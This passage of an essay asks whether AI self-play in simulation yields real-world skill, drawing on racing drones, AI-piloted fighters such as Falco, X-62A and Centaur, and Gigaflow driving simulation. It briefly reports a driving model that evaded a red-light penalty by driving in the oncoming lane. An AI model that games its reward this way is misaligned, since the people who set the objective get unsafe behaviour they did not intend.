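In a 2020 contest between AI pilots, two planes tried to point their guns at each other and nothing else mattered. Tim Grayson, then a director at DARPA, the US military's research agency, called aerial dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well" (quoted in *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article about the contest). In an actual war, the opponent could also fire a missile from far away, jam the radar or bomb the airfield. Each of these moves can lead to new countermeasures, and nobody can list them all in advance.

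Physics still limits how fast a missile can fly, and resources limit how many a country can build, but the premise requires only that these limits be too distant to matter. Go, for example, has a finite number of strategies, and neither people nor programs have run out of them.

A harder objection is that an AI that only fights can't use all these options. A program that flies a fighter chooses turns, speeds and shots, so it can't redesign its missiles however long it practices. Engineers design new weapons and factories build them. To benefit from this kind of openness, an AI would have to do research and manufacturing as well as fight, and its practice would then include experiments and prototypes that can take months. The premise may well be true of countries at war, but it isn't true of the drones, fighters and cars that researchers have trained AI to control so far.

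### A racing drone that beat champions

Whether AI can practice enough depends largely on how well skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world. Drone racing is an encouraging case. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions using only its own sensors and onboard computer.

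Swift's controller first trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight and measured how the drone's motion, and its estimates of its own position, differed from the simulation. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic errors of either kind, three rival methods could not complete a single lap, while Swift succeeded.

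The task was narrow. All the races took place on one track with seven gates and a lap of 75 meters. Swift relied on the track looking as it had in training, and it had not learned to recover from a crash. Its reaction delay was also only 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. Repeating the correction with more real flights barely improved performance, so this small task may have left little room for improvement.

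Swift's success is evidence that skills can transfer from simulation, but not that competition can teach them, because Swift never trained against an opponent. It didn't track its rival's position during a race and flew as fast as it could. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone, which training with opponents might have reduced.

Autonomous drones have since won races on tracks other than their developers' own. ESA (2025) reports that a drone from Delft University of Technology won a championship in Abu Dhabi, the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. The drone had a single forward-looking camera and beat three former world champions, according to *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, by the university's MAVLab.

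### Fighter aircraft

In the 2020 contest that Aviation Week described, an AI pilot called Falco won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 instructor. Its developer, Heron Systems, trained it for about five weeks against a league of 102 varied AI agents, much as DeepMind trained AlphaStar. Aviation Week reports that Falco practiced for billions of dogfights, and also that this practice was equivalent to 30 years of flying. Thirty years is less than a billion seconds, so the billions are probably individual training examples, of which Heron counted at least four billion.

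Falco had perfect information about both aircraft. Its gun was an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, which did damage whenever the target was inside it. The simulation also left out the safety rules that keep human pilots at least 500 feet apart in training. In the last fight, the instructor tried a new tactic, flying close to the minimum altitude, where earlier versions of Falco had often lost by going too low. But five fights gave a human little chance to search for a weakness. The program that found the ring attack on KataGo had far more practice against KataGo.

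The contest led into DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, or ACE. In December 2022, four teams installed their AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the program's manager as saying that the team found no major problems but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

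In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board never had to take control during the dogfights.

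These flights showed that AI could maneuver a real fighter safely at close range, but they are weak evidence of superior combat skill. When DefenseScoop published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the Pentagon had not said who won. The article quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, saying of DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed combat that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Kendall attributed the wins to the AI's faster reactions, which are a real advantage but not a new strategy.

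The clearest case of self-play reaching a real aircraft is Centaur, an AI pilot that the German company Helsing had compete against itself in a simulator of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter. Sprenger (2025), in *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge*, reports that by the company's calculation this gave Centaur the equivalent of 50 years of human pilot experience. Helsing's vice president for AI said Centaur gained that experience in only a few hours, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

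Centaur then controlled a Gripen E on three flights over the Baltic Sea. It maneuvered against a human-piloted Gripen and cued the pilot on board to fire simulated long-range missiles. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off data from the command network. Helsing (2025) said that Centaur could already control aircraft in complex missions at a human level, but did not report wins and losses. The flights show that a policy from self-play can work in a real fighter within about six months of the project's start.

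In 2026, the X-62A flew 27 intercepts under AI control in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). At that rate, a million intercepts would take almost 300,000 flights. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. Its program manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well such agents would perform and how far people could trust them in the confusion of modern war. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, close-range mock dogfights are now routine, and combat beyond visual range is the next step.

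### A billion kilometers of simulated driving

Gigaflow used self-play on a much larger scale. Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, which all use the same neural network but have different goals and rewards. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a computing cost of less than $5 per million kilometers, which works out to less than $8,000 for the whole run. A thousand real cars would crash constantly at first, and would have to drive day and night for nine and a half years to cover the same distance.

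The policy was trained without any examples of human driving, but it did better than the best specialized systems on three simulated driving benchmarks. In long tests of simulated traffic, it averaged over 3 million kilometers between incidents. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, but the comparison is unfair because all the other drivers in the simulation used the same network, with settings that prioritized safety.

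Scores on all three benchmarks leveled off during training, partly because the tests had little left to measure. On one benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, but the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another simulated vehicle caused the crash or the scenario began with a collision already under way. Even after its scores leveled off, the policy might still have been learning things that the tests didn't cover.

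Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and said that nobody could claim success in the physical world until someone had transferred such policies to real vehicles. Their agents received the positions and speeds of nearby traffic directly, with some noise, rather than inferring them from camera images.

The table compares how much each system practiced with how much its developers tested it in the physical world.

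| System | Practice in simulation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | 120 million steps | 25 races on one track |
| Falco | At least 4 billion training examples | None |
| Centaur | About 50 pilot-years | Three flights |
| Gigaflow | 1.6 billion kilometers | None |

### What a good enough simulation has to include

Even moving from one simulator to another can be difficult. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. Their models made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, until the training included random variation in how strongly the steering and acceleration responded. On one set of routes, their two final models scored 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy.

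This experiment was smaller than Apple's. Its two models were about a tenth of the size and had only 57 and 630 years of practice. But some of the failures came from the rules of the simulation. In training, a car lost reward for crossing a line on its side of the road while the light was red. One model learned to go around the line by driving in the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined.

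More detail makes a simulator slower. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes this tradeoff as worse for self-play, which needs billions of steps of experience. In military simulations, some of the detail may also be unavailable, and accurate data about an enemy's missiles is likely to be hard to get. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that real flight data is scarce, expensive and often classified, and that skills transfer better when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones.

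A simulation also needs realistic opponents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably general-sum, meaning one player's gain need not be another's loss. The same is true of war, where both sides can lose and both can gain from a truce.

This difference matters because a Nash equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. A player who finds one by practicing against copies of itself can safely use it against a stranger. General-sum games offer no such guarantee. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each earns 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. Agents that practice with copies of themselves could settle on either rule. An agent that has learned to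 keep left will earn 1 with its copies but 0 with people who keep right, and more self-play won't correct this.

For driving, the remedy may be simple. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 minutes of recorded human driving was enough to steer self-play toward policies that coordinate with human drivers. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it likewise combines self-play with data from real roads. A separate safety system checks the planned path before the truck follows it.

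These results suggest the strongest defense of simulated practice, which is that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect if a little real data can correct it, as 50 seconds of flight did for Swift. But a drone's aerodynamics change little between flights and drivers follow largely stable conventions, while an enemy has a reason to behave differently from the recordings. Developers can update the simulator after each surprise, but the pace of learning then depends partly on how often real conflict produces surprises, not just on computing speed.

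### Where AI can practice in the real medium

When a contest takes place on a computer, a simulation of it can be the same as the real thing. A program that plays Go against itself is playing real Go. A test copy of a web server can run the same code as the live server, so an attack that works on the copy will probably work on the live server if the settings match. Researchers can run thousands of trials at once and reset the system after each one. Attackers can also write new tools, and defenders can rewrite the software under attack, so the contest isn't limited to a fixed set of moves.

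Software therefore comes closest to satisfying all three premises at once. Even there, a copy of a company's network leaves out the employees who might notice an intruder or fall for a trick. A trial can show that one attack failed, but not that every possible attack would. Language models that train on code they write themselves have also stalled when they could no longer generate enough useful problems.

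Physical contests such as drone races are slower, but people can repeat them under similar conditions and measure the results. Air combat with several aircraft on each side is harder to repeat, because every trial needs crews, fuel and airspace. Nobody can rerun a war or a diplomatic crisis with one decision changed, and those involved remember what happened. Anyone simulating one has to guess, for example, how a population would respond to a blockade, and the agents then learn to succeed in a world built on that guess.

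### Competition as a route to general ability

Some researchers expect open-ended learning to lead to general intelligence. Jeff Clune, one of POET's developers, argued for a version of this view in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He proposed automating the design of neural networks, the design of their learning algorithms, and the creation of environments to learn in. His argument relies partly on the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have often replaced hand-designed ones, and partly on evolution, which produced human minds without a designer.

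Evolution proves that such a process can work, but not that it can work with a practical amount of computing. Clune's proposal doesn't depend on conflict. If progress in hide-and-seek stopped because its world was fixed, that is a reason to automate the creation of worlds, as Clune suggests, and to doubt that rivals alone are enough.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that data from people will not take AI far beyond human ability, and that agents will come to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. For instance, an agent that helps someone get fit might learn from the person's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton recognize that earlier agents, trained in simulators with precisely defined rewards, did not go on to solve open-ended problems in reality. They propose that agents learn from real experience over long periods.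 That seems feasible where an agent can act often and mistakes do little harm, which excludes most armed conflict.

Chen and colleagues are more skeptical. Their survey of self-improving AI ranks the signals a system can learn from by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and the system's own assessment of its work at the bottom. They find that systems with more reliable signals have improved themselves more. Training works better for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, than it does elsewhere. They conclude that the need for an outside check, training's tendency to collapse, and computing power still limit open-ended self-improvement. They also point out that a checker cannot choose which problems are worth solving.

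The outcome of a real armed conflict comes late and rarely as a learning signal. It seems very reliable, since one side often clearly wins, but it doesn't show which of thousands of decisions mattered. A simulated war can produce a result every few seconds, but that result is only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions.

The survey covers only published work, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of what the leading laboratories do. Its findings cover recent methods, so they don't rule out better ones. The two camps partly agree, because Silver and Sutton also want rewards that come from the world instead of from human opinion. They disagree mainly about how much of the world can supply such rewards often enough to learn from.

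### What a plateau in a small world can show

A counterexample from a small environment can refute a general claim, as KataGo's blind spot refutes the first premise. Making the environment larger only creates more situations in which copies of the same agent can share a blind spot.

We can't tell how many strategies a larger environment contains by watching agents exhaust a small one. Hide-and-seek agents may have nothing left to invent with two ramps and nine boxes, but an engineer with a factory can still invent new things.

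A learner that stalls in a small world will not necessarily stall in a larger one. More variety may help it discover strategies, as seems to have happened in hide-and-seek, but a larger world can also make training harder, as Neural MMO's largest maps did.

Results on small Hex boards could predict results on larger ones because only the board size changed. Real conflict differs from hide-and-seek in its goals, possible actions and participants, so there is no comparable trend to extend. Researchers could look for one by giving the same learners more freedom in stages, such as letting them first make tools from parts and then negotiate changes to the rules. If new strategies kept appearing for longer at each stage, that would support the argument from real conflict, but learners that stalled at the same point every time would more likely have reached their own limit.
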